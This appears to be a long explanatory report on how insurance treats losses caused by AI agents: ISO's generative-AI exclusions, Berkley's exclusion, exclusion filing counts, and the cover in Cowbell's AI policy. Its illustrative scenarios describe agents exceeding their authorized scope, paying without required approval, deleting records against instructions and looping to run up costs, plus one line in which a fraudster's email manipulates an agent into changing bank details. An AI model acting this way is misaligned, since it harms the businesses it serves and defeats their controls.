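AIUC benefits if businesses and insurers worry about silent cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. Still, one in five insurance professionals in a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher said their clients had suffered losses linked to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

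### The Geneva Association's table

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) provides a broader comparison, setting 14 AI risks against eight lines of insurance. The Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies, published it in October 2025. Of the 112 combinations, the report lists cover as available for 10, limited for 19, and excluded for 83 unless the buyer adds customized cover.

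| Line of insurance | Available | Limited |
|---|---|---|
| Media liability | Copyright and trademark infringement; defamation | Patent infringement; discrimination |
| Technology E&O and professional liability | Claims over faulty products or services | Copyright and trademark infringement; discrimination; privacy and security breaches |
| Product liability | None | Claims over faulty products or services; copyright and trademark infringement; bodily injury; property damage |
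| General liability | Product recall | Copyright and trademark infringement; defamation; bodily injury; property damage |
| Intellectual property | Copyright and trademark infringement; patent infringement | Product recall |
| Cyber | Privacy and security breaches; business interruption | Copyright and trademark infringement; patent infringement; discrimination; bodily injury; property damage |
| Directors' and officers' | Breach of directors' or officers' duties | None |
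| Employment practices | Discrimination | None |

Three risks fall outside all eight insurance lines: market manipulation, autonomous weapons and the loss of financial assets. The last matters most to a small business whose agent makes payments. Jia and colleagues note that covering it requires a crime policy, which is not among the eight.

The 83 exclusions make coverage look worse than it is, because many are ordinary divisions between policies. Nobody expects an employment policy to pay for patent infringement, with or without AI. Coverage for nine of the 14 risks is available under at least one line, but a business would have to buy seven of the eight lines to cover all nine, and a firm of eight people is unlikely to have more than two or three. The table also seems wrong to list product recall as available under general liability, since the standard CGL form excludes the cost of recalling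 the business's own products.

Jia and colleagues adapted the table from a 2023 Aon fact sheet, hosted by the Food and Drink Federation (2023), a British trade body, so it predates the exclusions of 2026. Aon called the entries "common coverage starting points" and warned that cover varies with each risk. Jia and colleagues reported in 2025 that many cyber and E&O policies had already started to exclude generative AI.

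### The case that existing policies are enough

Lawyers who represent policyholders are more optimistic. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* says that many AI losses are traditional risks that involve new technology, and that existing policies may well cover them unless the insurer has excluded them. A self-driving vehicle accident often falls under a general or product liability policy. Employment practices cover may apply to bias in an AI hiring tool, and cyber or property cover may apply to a failed logistics platform.

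Covington's *How Insurance Policies Can Cover Generative AI Risks* (2023) takes a similar view in a UK context, but warns that insurers may cite exclusions or gaps in the wording. CSIS, which does not represent policyholders, goes further. It describes today's broad business policies as "generally agreed to cover AI", but expects many insurers to remove that cover at renewal.

Jones Day also relies on two long-standing rules: courts expect insurers to write exclusions clearly, and they interpret those exclusions narrowly. An insurer that wanted to avoid paying for AI-written slogans could have said so in the policy. This argument is strong for the slogan and injured-customer claims, because both fit the main promise of a CGL policy and the insurer would need an exclusion to deny them.

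The same argument is much weaker for the deleted records. In most US courts, the policyholder must first prove that the loss falls within the policy's coverage, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. If a cyber policy pays only after a security breach and there was none, the loss isn't covered, however narrowly a court reads the exclusions. Cowbell's coverage is meant for this kind of loss because it is triggered when an AI tool acts beyond its authorized scope.

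Arguing for coverage can cost a business money even when its argument is good. If a customer sues the plumbing company over a burn, the CGL insurer usually has to provide a lawyer early on if the claim might be covered. But if the company claims $15,000 for its own lost records and the cyber insurer refuses, the company has to hire its own lawyer, whose bill could easily exceed the claim.

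## What do the new ISO exclusions remove, and how widely are they used?

A commercial general liability (CGL) policy would probably pay for the plumbing company's infringing advertisement and for its burned customer, unless the insurer has added an AI exclusion. Insurers have had three standard exclusions available since January 2026, and the broadest removes coverage for both claims. That exclusion makes little difference for the deleted records or the underpriced boiler, which the policy did not cover anyway. Insurers have filed AI exclusions with regulators in almost every state, but nobody seems to have published a count of the policies that contain them.

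### The three forms

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) wrote the exclusions as short endorsements that insurers may add to a policy. PropertyCasualty360, an insurance trade publication, reproduces the full text. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, so it suits an insurer that wants to avoid claims over AI-written advertisements but still cover injuries to customers.

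CG 35 08, which appears in full in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), amends only a separate products and completed operations policy part, which a business buys when it wants that cover by itself. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the form as aimed at completed operations, the cover a contractor relies on after finishing a job, but this could mislead contractors with an ordinary CGL policy. A plumbing company with an ordinary CGL policy has its completed operations cover inside that policy, so the form to look for is CG 40 47. If a water heater bursts a year after the company installed it to an AI-written specification, an insurer that had attached CG 40 47 could refuse the claim.

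ISO published six AI forms in July 2025, according to Rosanes. The other three are probably versions for umbrella policies, which pay once a loss exceeds the limit of the CGL policy. Verisk's *Core Lines 2025 Year In Review Report* lists updates to both the umbrella and general liability endorsements.

### Is an agent that pays invoices "generative"?

All three forms define generative AI the same way, as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses". The definition lists text, images, audio, video and code as examples, but is not limited to them. Verisk, ISO's parent company, based the definition on ones from government sources and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from the Big "I", a trade association of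 independent insurance agents.

The definition is based on what a system can do, so a system can meet it even if it wasn't creating anything when the harm occurred. Most of today's AI agents run on language models, so an agent that pays invoices can write text even if the company never asks it to. The payment itself usually starts as text, because the model writes a command with the payee and the amount, which ordinary software then carries out. An insurer would have a strong argument that such an agent is generative AI.

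The company could argue that the exclusion is about content, and that paying a bill is not content. It could cite Rosanes, who wrote in the insurance press, summarizing the study by Trout and colleagues, that agents differ from chatbots because "they carry out tasks rather than generate responses". Real doubt about the wording would help the company, but this argument depends on what the agent did, while the definition refers to what the agent can do.

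The argument is stronger for software that learned from data but only sorts or scores items, such as a program that flags suspicious invoices. An insurer might call the flag a "response". If a court agreed, almost any machine learning system would count as generative AI, and the word "generative" would have no effect.

The dispute will rarely matter for invoices under a CGL policy, because a misdirected payment is a purely financial loss. It matters when an agent's action leads to physical harm. Suppose the plumbing company's agent orders the wrong pressure valve, a plumber fits it, and the customer's water heater bursts. The customer never read anything the agent wrote, but the insurer would say the damage arose out of generative AI.

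A separate ISO exclusion for AI agents would remove the doubt, but ISO does not appear to have filed one by early December 2026. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the current forms, discussed them in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026), which does not mention an agent form. But Verisk runs a service for draft policy wording, so an agent exclusion could be in preparation without appearing in any state's records.

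Some insurers have written their own exclusions. Insuraviews, a company that analyzes insurers' filings with state regulators, found definitions of generative AI that expressly include autonomous agents, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. A business with such an exclusion in its policy could not argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because its agent only carries out tasks.

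### How far "arising out of" reaches

Courts in many states read "arising out of" broadly. They may ask only whether the injury would have happened without the excluded thing, or whether the two have some real causal connection. A few read the phrase more narrowly in exclusions. South Carolina's courts, for example, have read it there to mean "caused by". The same endorsement could therefore defeat a claim in one state but not in another.

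The ISO forms do not require AI to be the main cause of a claim. Rosanes warns that a contractor who used AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job could have a later claim excluded. Matt Levin, head of research at the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, was more cautious in the same article: "If that work contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply."

To see why Levin's condition matters, suppose the plumbing company uses AI to price a new bathroom, and a plumber later drops a wrench on the customer's foot. Most courts would probably not apply the exclusion, because the estimate helped win the job but had nothing to do with the injury. The insurer would have a much stronger case if the AI had specified a pipe too weak for the water pressure and the pipe burst.

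Many contractors already use AI in this way. Rosanes cites a survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders by the software company ServiceTitan, in which 38 percent of contractors reported a measurable business effect from AI, up from 17 percent in 2025. Cost estimating was the most common use.

Having a person check AI-generated work lowers the chance of an accident, but may not give a business any more coverage. *What construction companies should know*, a guide from the insurance broker Gallagher, gives the example of an AI-assisted drawing with an error that contributes to a structural failure. Even if project staff had reviewed and approved the drawing, the insurer could argue that the loss arose out of generative AI. So CG 40 47 also affects businesses that have no AI agents and only use a chatbot for drafting.

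The forms also don't specify whose AI the exclusions apply to. If a boiler manufacturer's support chatbot gives a plumber the wrong gas pressure and a customer is hurt, the plumbing company's insurer could invoke the exclusion to deny the claim, even though the company neither bought nor controlled the chatbot. Insuraviews' presenters noticed that the definitions in the filings they studied also did not separate a company's own tools from outside services.

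The wording gives policyholders one argument against the AI exclusion. ISO introduced an assault and battery exclusion in the same set of forms, and PropertyCasualty360 prints both. The assault exclusion expressly applies to "actual, alleged or threatened" assaults "committed by anyone", and to negligent hiring, training and supervision. The AI exclusion contains none of these phrases. If the burned customer sued the plumbing company for failing to supervise its agent, the company's lawyer could argue that ISO knew how to exclude such a claim and chose not to do so for AI. This might help, but it would help less in a state that reads "arising out of" broadly, because the customer would not have been burned without the agent's advice.

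No court appears to have interpreted any of the three forms. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July that there had not yet been a bellwether case, and in December *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) still described the coverage disputes as lying in the future. This delay is normal, because someone has to be hurt, sue and have the business's insurer refuse the claim before a court needs to decide what the exclusion means, and the forms have been available for less than a year.

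### What happens to the four test losses

The table shows the effect of the two forms that an ordinary CGL policy might contain.

| Loss | No AI exclusion | With CG 40 48 | With CG 40 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written advertising infringes a competitor's slogan | Likely covered | Removed | Removed |
| A customer is injured after following an agent's unsafe advice | Likely covered | Still likely covered | Removed |
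| An agent deletes the company's records | Unlikely to be covered | No change | No change |
| An outsider's planted instructions make an agent leak customer data | Unlikely to be covered | Any remaining privacy cover removed | Any remaining privacy cover removed |

CG 40 47 thus removes coverage for the two claims that CGL was likely to pay. It would also exclude the flooded kitchen claim if the agent had told the customer that the pipe was ready. Losing this coverage is serious for a small firm, because a badly burned customer can sue for far more than the company earns in a year. The firm would also lose the lawyer its insurer would have provided.

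But even before the new exclusions, CGL did not cover the losses most typical of AI agents. It would not have paid for the $900 lost on the boiler quote, the $60,000 sent to a fraudster, the $15,000 spent rebuilding records or the $80,000 of useless pipework. The exclusions give the plumbing company good reason to worry about injuries and advertising, but they explain only part of the need for a policy like Cowbell's.

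The ISO forms also do not change the company's cyber and crime policies, which have their own wording. A business has to check each one separately.

### Berkley's broader exclusion

W.R. Berkley, a large US commercial insurer, wrote a wider exclusion that it calls "absolute." It intends the exclusion for three other types of liability insurance: errors and omissions (E&O), directors' and officers', and fiduciary. Directors' and officers' policies cover claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it, and fiduciary policies cover claims over the management of employee benefit plans.

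Berkley will not pay for a claim connected with "any actual or alleged use" of AI, or with deploying or developing it, by the customer or anyone else, according to the wording quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Insurance Journal's summary also lists claims over a company's AI policies and procedures, its breach of any legal duty in using AI, and its failure to spot AI-made content from someone else.

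The exclusion covers more than generative AI, so it can apply to an invoice agent whether or not the agent "creates content". It also applies when AI use is only alleged, and CSIS points out that an insurer can invoke it even if the plaintiff's assertion that AI was involved is weak.

More importantly, E&O policies cover financial losses. Suppose a small bookkeeping firm's agent files a client's tax return late, and the client has to pay a $20,000 penalty (an invented figure). An E&O policy would normally pay the client's claim, which CGL does not cover. If the E&O policy contained Berkley's exclusion, the firm would probably have to pay the $20,000 itself, which makes Berkley's wording a bigger threat to this firm than anything in the ISO forms.

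Courts may not apply Berkley's exclusion as broadly as it is worded. Read literally, it could exclude a claim about an important email that an AI spam filter had hidden. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an exclusion that would leave customers with almost none of the cover they paid for. As more office software includes AI, Berkley's customers will have a stronger argument that its exclusion does this. McMullin expects the first lawsuits over AI exclusions to involve E&O and directors' and officers' policies. There is no public count of the policies that contain Berkley's version, and Insurance Journal could not reach the company for comment.

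### How many insurers have filed exclusions?

An admitted insurer must file an exclusion with each state and wait for the state to approve it or let it take effect before attaching it to a customer's policy, usually at renewal. News reports often don't distinguish between these steps.

Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, from 49 states and the District of Columbia. There had been none in mid-2025. All but 123 of the records involved policies that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. These included commercial general liability, umbrella, and errors and omissions policies, as well as businessowners policies, which combine property and liability cover for small firms.

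The total averages about 82 records per jurisdiction, which is plausible given that CSIS found more than 60 property and casualty insurers had filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Insuraviews found that seven insurers made over 60 percent of the filings it studied, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28 percent.

Of the 4,078 records, 2,369 were already in force, meaning the insurer was allowed to use the form. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) later cited this number, but its headline is wrong because the number counts filing records for several types of insurance, not CGL policies. An insurer that files one form in 49 states probably creates at least 49 records without changing any customer's policy. The number of policies with an exclusion could be far higher or far lower than 2,369.

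Insurers may file a form without using it. The Big "I" explains that they file early to keep their options open and start the approval process, then apply the form case by case. AIG, for example, has filed an AI exclusion but said publicly that it has no current plans to use it, according to CSIS.

Filing records also miss non-admitted insurers, some of which had introduced AI exclusions before the ISO forms took effect, according to the Big "I".

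### How often do regulators approve them?

Two figures from April 2026 on how often state regulators approve AI exclusions seem to conflict. The news site The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI losses. CSIS repeats this figure, but its list of main findings omits the detail about large insurers. Insuraviews reviewed forms filed between 1 January and 21 April and found that regulators had approved just over 41 percent of generative AI exclusions and rejected fewer than 1 percent.

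Both figures can be right. At Insuraviews' rates, regulators had approved about 41 of every 100 requests, rejected at most one, and neither approved nor rejected the other 58 or so. Many of those 58 were probably still awaiting a decision, since the oldest was less than four months old. In some states, insurers can also start using a form without formal approval, and a count of approvals may omit such forms. If The Information looked at older requests, or counted a form as approved once an insurer could use it, its figure would be higher even if regulators had behaved no differently. The two figures also cover different groups of insurers.

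By the end of July, 58 percent of Trades Coverage's records were in force. This is consistent with regulators gradually clearing a backlog, though Trades Coverage and Insuraviews counted different things.

The low rejection rate is more informative than either approval rate because, according to Insuraviews' presenters, regulators normally reject far more forms when insurers introduce something this new. The few rejections they found were for exclusions that were too broad, defined generative AI poorly, tried to remove the insurer's duty to defend the customer, or conflicted with new state AI laws. A small business can't expect its state insurance department to reject an exclusion that follows ISO's wording.

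### How many policies contain one?

No public figure exists for the number or share of policies with an AI exclusion. Lam, who helped write the forms, did not know in July how many insurers were adopting them. The most direct evidence is Gallagher's statement in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* that the exclusions have started to appear in commercial general liability policies.

In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market with no clear standard, in which most insurers were still silent on AI. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through CGL and E&O policies. Both accounts can be true, since exclusions can spread quickly and still be absent from most policies, but neither gives the number of renewals that included one.

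In 2025, George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurance company Testudo, told the Big "I" that 95 percent of insurers would "immediately employ these exclusions". The reports from 2026 do not support a figure that high. Testudo sells cover to businesses whose ordinary policies exclude AI, so it had a reason to expect rapid adoption.

Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* puts the share of US property and casualty policies that rely on ISO forms at about 82 percent. The AI forms are optional, so this is the share of policies that ISO's work could affect, not the share that have the exclusion.

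Better evidence of how widely insurers use the exclusions may come in 2027. Most CGL policies last a year, so a business that renewed on 1 December 2025 would not normally face the January 2026 forms until December 2026. Many commercial policies renew on 1 January, the day Cowbell's sales begin.

Most policies include a list of attached forms, so the plumbing company can check that list for CG 40 47 or CG 40 48. It should also ask its broker about any exclusions the insurer wrote itself, since those will have different form numbers.

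### Do exclusions keep insurers in the market?

Lam argues that they do, because without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk", as he told Insurance Journal. The plumbing company could then lose its cover for ordinary floods and broken windows because its insurer was worried about AI claims. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which CSIS quotes, wrote in February 2026 that CGL insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks.

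Lam's argument is strongest where one fault can cause many claims. Lyons gives the example of an AI vision system on a production line that passes an entire defective batch before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims rather than one bad unit. The argument is weaker for a single injury, such as a customer's burned hand. Insurers know roughly what burns cost and already charge plumbers for the risk of causing them, but they don't know whether an agent gives dangerous advice more often than a plumber does.

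The rise in lawsuits also gives insurers reason for caution. Gallagher found that AI-related suits grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, although growth that large usually means the starting number was small. The largest categories were patent infringement (11.9 percent), copyright infringement (11.2 percent), and personal claims such as privacy violations (10.2 percent). CGL policies generally exclude patent claims already, and CG 40 48 would exclude much of the rest. The figures therefore support that narrow exclusion better than they support CG 40 47, which also removes coverage for injuries.

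CSIS, the most forceful critic, argues that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal", because many businesses effectively cannot do what they cannot insure. That may be true of a hospital or a bank, but a plumbing company is more likely to keep using its AI agent without noticing the new endorsement until a customer sues.

The gap can also cause problems with contracts. Gallagher warns that many project owners and public agencies still assume a standard ISO policy broadly covers injury and damage claims. A contractor could win a job by showing them proof of CGL insurance but have no coverage for an accident involving AI.

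John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, also warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Insuraviews' presenters expect some insurers to make exceptions for AI use that the customer has disclosed and can audit. McMullin thinks competition will discourage other insurers from using aggressive exclusions, because they make a policy harder to sell.

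When insurers exclude AI, their customers have fewer alternatives than customers had when ISO excluded cyber losses. Rosanes notes that standalone cyber policies were already on sale then, whereas in August 2026 no admitted product replaced the AI cover that CGL policies were losing. Cowbell's policy is non-admitted, so it will not change this.

The exclusions could help businesses whose policies do not contain them. PropertyCasualty360's analysis presents the forms as a clarification, because the standard CGL policy was never written with generative AI in mind. But it also concludes that adding one will generally reduce coverage, because nothing excluded these losses before. If the plumbing company's policy has no AI exclusion and its insurer refuses to pay for the burned customer, the company's lawyer can argue that the standard policy must already cover such losses, since otherwise an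 exclusion would have no coverage to remove.

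## What does the Cowbell policy cover, and what would it pay?

Cowbell's policy pays only if an AI Incident has happened and the policy covers the kind of cost that followed. When the plumbing company's agent quotes $3,900 for a $4,800 boiler, it produces an inaccurate output, which Cowbell counts as an AI Incident. But Cowbell has not named any coverage that would clearly replace the missing $900, so the company could still receive nothing.

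### What counts as an AI Incident?

Cowbell's trigger has nine branches, according to Insurance Journal. The examples in the table are invented.

| Branch of the trigger | Example at the plumbing company |
|---|---|
| Exceeding authorized scope | The owner lets the agent order parts, and it signs a two-year supply contract |
| Acting without required approval | The agent pays a $9,000 invoice that the owner was supposed to approve |
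| Exposing data without authorization | The agent sends one customer another customer's address and alarm code |
| Inaccurate or unsafe output | The agent tells a customer who smells gas to relight the boiler |
| Failing to operate within established controls | The agent makes 60 payments in a day despite a limit of ten |
| Adversarial manipulation | A fraudster's email causes the agent to change a supplier's bank details |
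| Unstable behavior | The agent quotes one customer three prices for the same job within an hour |
| Model drift | The agent books jobs accurately for months, then makes more and more mistakes |
| Algorithmic discrimination | The agent gives later appointments to customers in mostly Black neighborhoods |

The branches overlap. The $9,000 payment might also exceed the agent's scope and break a control. This helps the customer, who needs to prove only one branch.

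Two branches, model drift and unstable behavior, are vague. Model drift usually means that a model becomes less accurate as the world grows less like its training data, but some people also use the term for changes after a vendor's update. To prove drift, the company would need records of how well its agent used to work, which few small firms keep. Cowbell has not explained what it means by unstable behavior.

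The trigger also refers to an "AI tool" rather than an AI agent. A chatbot that drafts text for an employee is an AI tool in the ordinary sense, so the policy might apply to more than the agents in Cowbell's publicity. But the policy could define the term more narrowly.

### How the trigger differs from older ones

Cowbell's AI liability insurance differs from its older *Cyber Risk Insurance Policy* (2021), which the town of Canton, Connecticut, bought for 2021–22. The older policy pays mainly after a privacy incident, a network security incident or a cyber crime. Its definition of "unauthorized use" requires a "person or persons" to misuse the computer system. Its cover for social engineering fraud requires a criminal to deceive a director, an employee or someone else on a list of people who work for the customer. An AI agent is not on that list, so this cover would probably not apply to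 the plumbing company's $60,000 payment to a fraudster.

Cowbell may have changed its cyber wording since then, but other current policies use this kind of trigger. For example, a 2026 cyber endorsement from the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund, which insures Oregon lawyers, mainly covers liability from a data breach or security breach.

Errors and omissions (E&O) policies require a complaint from a client, but they don't require an intruder. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that insurers wrote liability policies with a human decision-maker in mind, so the wording may not clearly cover a system that acts without direct human input.

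An AI Incident depends on what the software did, and doesn't require a break-in or a careless employee. Coverage for the business's own losses doesn't require a complaint from anyone outside it either. Covering incidents on this basis is the main thing the new policy adds, although some parts of the definition still depend on human decisions. For example, an agent can exceed its authorized scope only if someone decided what that scope was.

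### Cover for the business's own losses

Cowbell has named five first-party items. **AI incident response** covers the cost of investigating and containing an incident, isolating the tool and preserving evidence. Agents keep few records, as Li pointed out, so a plumbing company that resets its agent to get it working again might erase the only proof of its claim. Cowbell's 2021 cyber form requires customers to get the insurer's consent before incurring such costs. If the AI policy has the same rule, a company that hires a consultant without that consent may have to pay the bill itself.

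**Output correction** covers the cost of correcting or withdrawing bad output and notifying the people who received it. If the agent emails a wrong boiler price to 300 customers, the policy might pay $2,000 (an invented figure) for a mailing to correct it. If 20 customers have already accepted the price and the company loses $900 on each boiler, this item doesn't appear to cover the $18,000 loss.

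**Direct transaction loss** covers "unrecovered funds" that the business lost through manipulation, unapproved actions or control failures. Those three causes are narrower than the nine branches of the trigger. Suppose the business lets the agent pay any invoice, and the agent misreads $1,800 as $18,000 and pays that amount. The misreading is an inaccurate output and therefore an AI Incident. But nobody manipulated the agent, the payment needed no approval, and the business had set no control that could fail. The business could argue that the misreading was a control failure, though that would make "control failure" mean little more than "mistake".

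The word "funds" could also limit coverage. When the agent ordered $80,000 of useless pipework, the company received the pipes it had paid for, so an insurer might call that a bad purchase rather than a loss of funds.

**Runaway cost** covers unauthorized AI usage charges from looping, escalating tasks or a failure to enforce spending limits. Many AI vendors charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so an agent that keeps repeating a task or starting new agents can run up a large bill overnight. A business that pays a flat monthly fee has little need for this coverage.

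**LLMjacking** happens when a thief uses a business's stolen login or API key to run AI models at the business's expense. An API key is a code that lets one program use another, with the use billed to the key's owner. Ropes & Gray calls LLMjacking a hybrid of cyber risk and AI risk, which makes coverage uncertain. A cyber policy may cover the break-in, but it may not cover the usage charges.

LLMjacking cover pays for AI charges in much the same way that Cowbell's 2021 cyber form pays the phone bill when an outsider hacks the customer's telephone system. It is the only first-party item that always involves an intruder. It is hard to place among the nine branches because the AI tool may have worked correctly while the intruder was using it. Cowbell introduced its list of branches with the word "includes", so the full definition may contain another branch that fits.

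#### Deleted records

None of the five items clearly covers rebuilding deleted records or replacing lost income. Insurance Journal's report mentions deleted records as a consequence of agents going rogue, and describes the policy as addressing the cost of "restoring operations". An agent that deletes three years of job records against instructions would probably trigger the policy. But incident response covers finding out what happened and stopping it, which is different from re-entering the records. It is therefore unclear whether the policy would cover the $15,000 cost of rebuilding them, though Cowbell says its list of items is not complete.

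### Claims, regulators and punitive damages

Third-party cover may pay for defense costs, settlements and damages when someone brings a claim after an AI Incident. Cowbell lists claims for algorithmic discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, bodily injury and property damage. The injury or damage must result from someone relying on AI output, or from what Cowbell calls an "autonomous digital action".

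This coverage would restore much of what the ISO exclusion CG 40 47 removes from a commercial general liability (CGL) policy. It should cover claims from the customer who relit the boiler and got burned, and from the one whose kitchen flooded after the agent said a pipe was ready. If the agent ordered the wrong valve and a plumber fitted it, the order would probably count as an autonomous digital action, but the insurer could argue that the plumber caused the damage.

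The list omits claims for purely financial loss, such as Jake Moffatt's claim over the Air Canada chatbot. It also omits privacy claims, although exposing data is one of the events that can trigger coverage. Cowbell may well cover both, since one of its own examples is a lawsuit over a financial loss. A buyer should still check the policy wording for both, because they are among the claims an agent is most likely to cause.

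A large first-party loss could also reduce the money left for a lawsuit. Cowbell's 2021 cyber form has a single limit for the customer's own losses, legal costs and damages combined. If the AI policy works the same way with a $1 million limit, a $300,000 payment for misdirected funds would leave $700,000 for everything else that year. The 2021 form also limits what the insurer pays if the customer refuses a settlement that the insurer recommends and the claimant accepts. In that case, the insurer pays no more than the settlement amount, the defense costs up to that point and half of the later costs.

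The AI policy may also cover regulatory proceedings. That could make it broader than the 2021 form, which pays regulators' fines only after a privacy incident. For example, the AI policy might pay for a lawyer if a state civil rights agency investigated how the plumbing company's agent allocates appointments.

Cover for fines, penalties, consumer redress and punitive damages is less certain, because Cowbell offers to pay some of them only "where permitted by law". Consumer redress is money that a regulator orders a business to pay to affected customers. Punitive damages are money that a court awards on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Some states, including California and New York, generally do not let insurers pay punitive damages for the insured's own misconduct. The insurer Corgi notes that fines are often uninsurable too, but that the legal cost of answering an investigation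 can still be large. A small firm may therefore benefit more from cover for legal fees than from cover for the fine.

Cowbell's 2021 form applies whichever relevant law most favors insuring punitive damages. Cowbell has not said whether the AI policy does the same.

### The accounts payable agent

Bacudo reports three examples Cowbell gave of incidents it intends the policy to address. In one, an agent that pays suppliers misreads which invoices have been approved. It pays some bills twice and pays for canceled orders, all without human sign-off. One supplier then goes into liquidation, so the business cannot get all the money back.

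Suppose an AI agent wrongly pays out $180,000 without the required approval (all figures in this example are invented). The business recovers $110,000 and spends $25,000 on an investigation. Acting without required approval is the trigger for coverage, and the relevant items are direct transaction loss and incident response. The policy has a $50,000 sublimit on transaction loss and a $10,000 retention, which the insurer subtracts last.

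| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wrongly paid | $180,000 |
| Recovered from suppliers | $110,000 |
| Unrecovered funds | $70,000 |
| Payable for transaction loss, after the $50,000 sublimit | $50,000 |
| Investigation costs | $25,000 |
| Total before the retention | $75,000 |
| Retention | $10,000 |
| **The policy pays** | **$65,000** |

The business has lost $95,000 in all, so it bears $30,000 itself. Of that, $20,000 is above the sublimit and $10,000 is the retention.

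The payout depends on whether the insurer applies the sublimit or the retention first. If the insurer subtracted the retention from the $70,000 first, the remaining $60,000 would still exceed the sublimit. The policy would then pay $75,000, and the business would bear only $20,000. A clause that sets the order could therefore change the payout by $10,000, the full amount of the retention.

The insurer and the business would probably dispute whether approval was missing. If an employee had mistakenly marked a canceled order as approved, the insurer could argue that the agent had the approval it needed. If the order was correctly marked "pending" and the agent misread it, the business has a good claim.

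The insurer and the business could also disagree about timing, because a liquidation can take years. The insurer might want to wait until the business knows how much it will recover, but the business needs the money now. If the insurer pays early and the liquidator later pays out $14,000, the policy would have to specify whether that money goes first to the insurer or toward the $30,000 the business bore.

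Even with these doubts, $65,000 is an improvement. A crime policy would probably pay nothing because nobody was dishonest, and Cowbell's 2021 cyber form excludes lost money unless a covered cyber crime or fraudulent transfer caused the loss.

### The quoting agent that loops

In Cowbell's second example, a quoting agent gets stuck in a loop, launching more agents and sending customers wrong quotes. Because spending controls are weak, the charges grow until the business suspends the system.

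The incident fits both unstable behavior and inaccurate output. The runaway cost item should cover the extra usage charges, output correction the cost of contacting customers, and incident response the cost of the investigation. Suppose, using invented figures, that these come to $12,000, $1,000 and $4,000, and that five customers have accepted quotes that were $900 too low. If the retention is $10,000 and no sublimit reduces the payment, the policy pays $7,000 of the $17,000. The business pays the other $10,000 and, if it has to honor the quotes, loses another $4,500 that no named item covers.

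The insurer and the business might disagree about whether the policy covers a business that never set a spending limit. The insurer could argue that "failures to enforce spending limits" applies only if there was a limit to enforce. The business could reply that Cowbell lists looping and escalating tasks as separate causes, and that Cowbell's own example involves weak controls. The business's argument seems stronger, unless the policy makes a spending limit a condition of coverage.

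Delay could also lead to a dispute. If the vendor emailed a warning on Friday and nobody read it until Monday, the insurer might refuse to cover the weekend's charges. A small firm often has nobody watching its software outside office hours, which is one reason it uses an agent.

### The bookkeeping agent that files wrong tax returns

In the third example, a bookkeeping firm's agent uses outdated tax rates and files clients' returns without human review. The clients have to pay penalties and interest. They ask the firm to reimburse them, and some sue.

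The trigger is inaccurate output. If the firm's rules required a person to review each return, the agent also acted without required approval. Model drift fits less well, because the agent may have performed exactly as before while the tax rates changed. The main coverage is third-party liability, and output correction coverage might pay to notify clients and file amended returns.

A client who paid $22,000 in tax instead of the $30,000 due still owes the other $8,000. The bookkeeping firm is normally not liable to the client for that tax, because it didn't cause the debt, but it is usually liable for the penalty. US courts disagree about whether the firm is also liable for the interest, since the client had the use of the money in the meantime.

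The harder dispute is whether this policy or the firm's E&O policy should pay. A bookkeeper who files a wrong return has made an ordinary professional mistake, whether or not they used an agent. Cowbell's 2021 cyber form excludes claims over professional services, apart from some privacy obligations, and an insurer could put a similar exclusion in an AI policy to avoid duplicating E&O cover. A complete exclusion seems unlikely because it would rule out Cowbell's own example, but the policy might pay only after the E&O policy has paid.

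The example is most useful to a firm whose E&O policy has an AI exclusion, such as Berkley's. Without the Cowbell policy, that firm would probably have no insurance for the claim.

### When the business gave vague instructions

Small businesses rarely write down what their software is allowed to do. Suppose the plumbing company's owner types "take care of our suppliers", and the agent agrees to pay them all within seven days instead of 30. The owner would say that nobody authorized the agent to change payment terms, but the insurer could say that the instruction was broad enough to include it.

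"Authorized scope" could mean at least two things. If it means whatever the agent's login allowed, an agent could hardly ever exceed it. If it means whatever the owner would have wanted, almost every bad result would fall outside it. A policy's definition should fall somewhere between the two, perhaps based on written instructions, software permissions and how the business had used the agent before. If the wording is unclear, a US court will usually favor the policyholder, but the business still has to prove what it told the agent.

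A one-page list of what the agent may do would help the company tell its insurer that the agent had exceeded its scope. The company could still owe customers money for what the agent promised, because they never saw the list.

### When the answer was merely wrong

Cowbell's trigger includes inaccurate output, so under a literal reading, a single wrong answer is an AI Incident. Few wrong answers will become claims, because most cost too little to exceed the retention.

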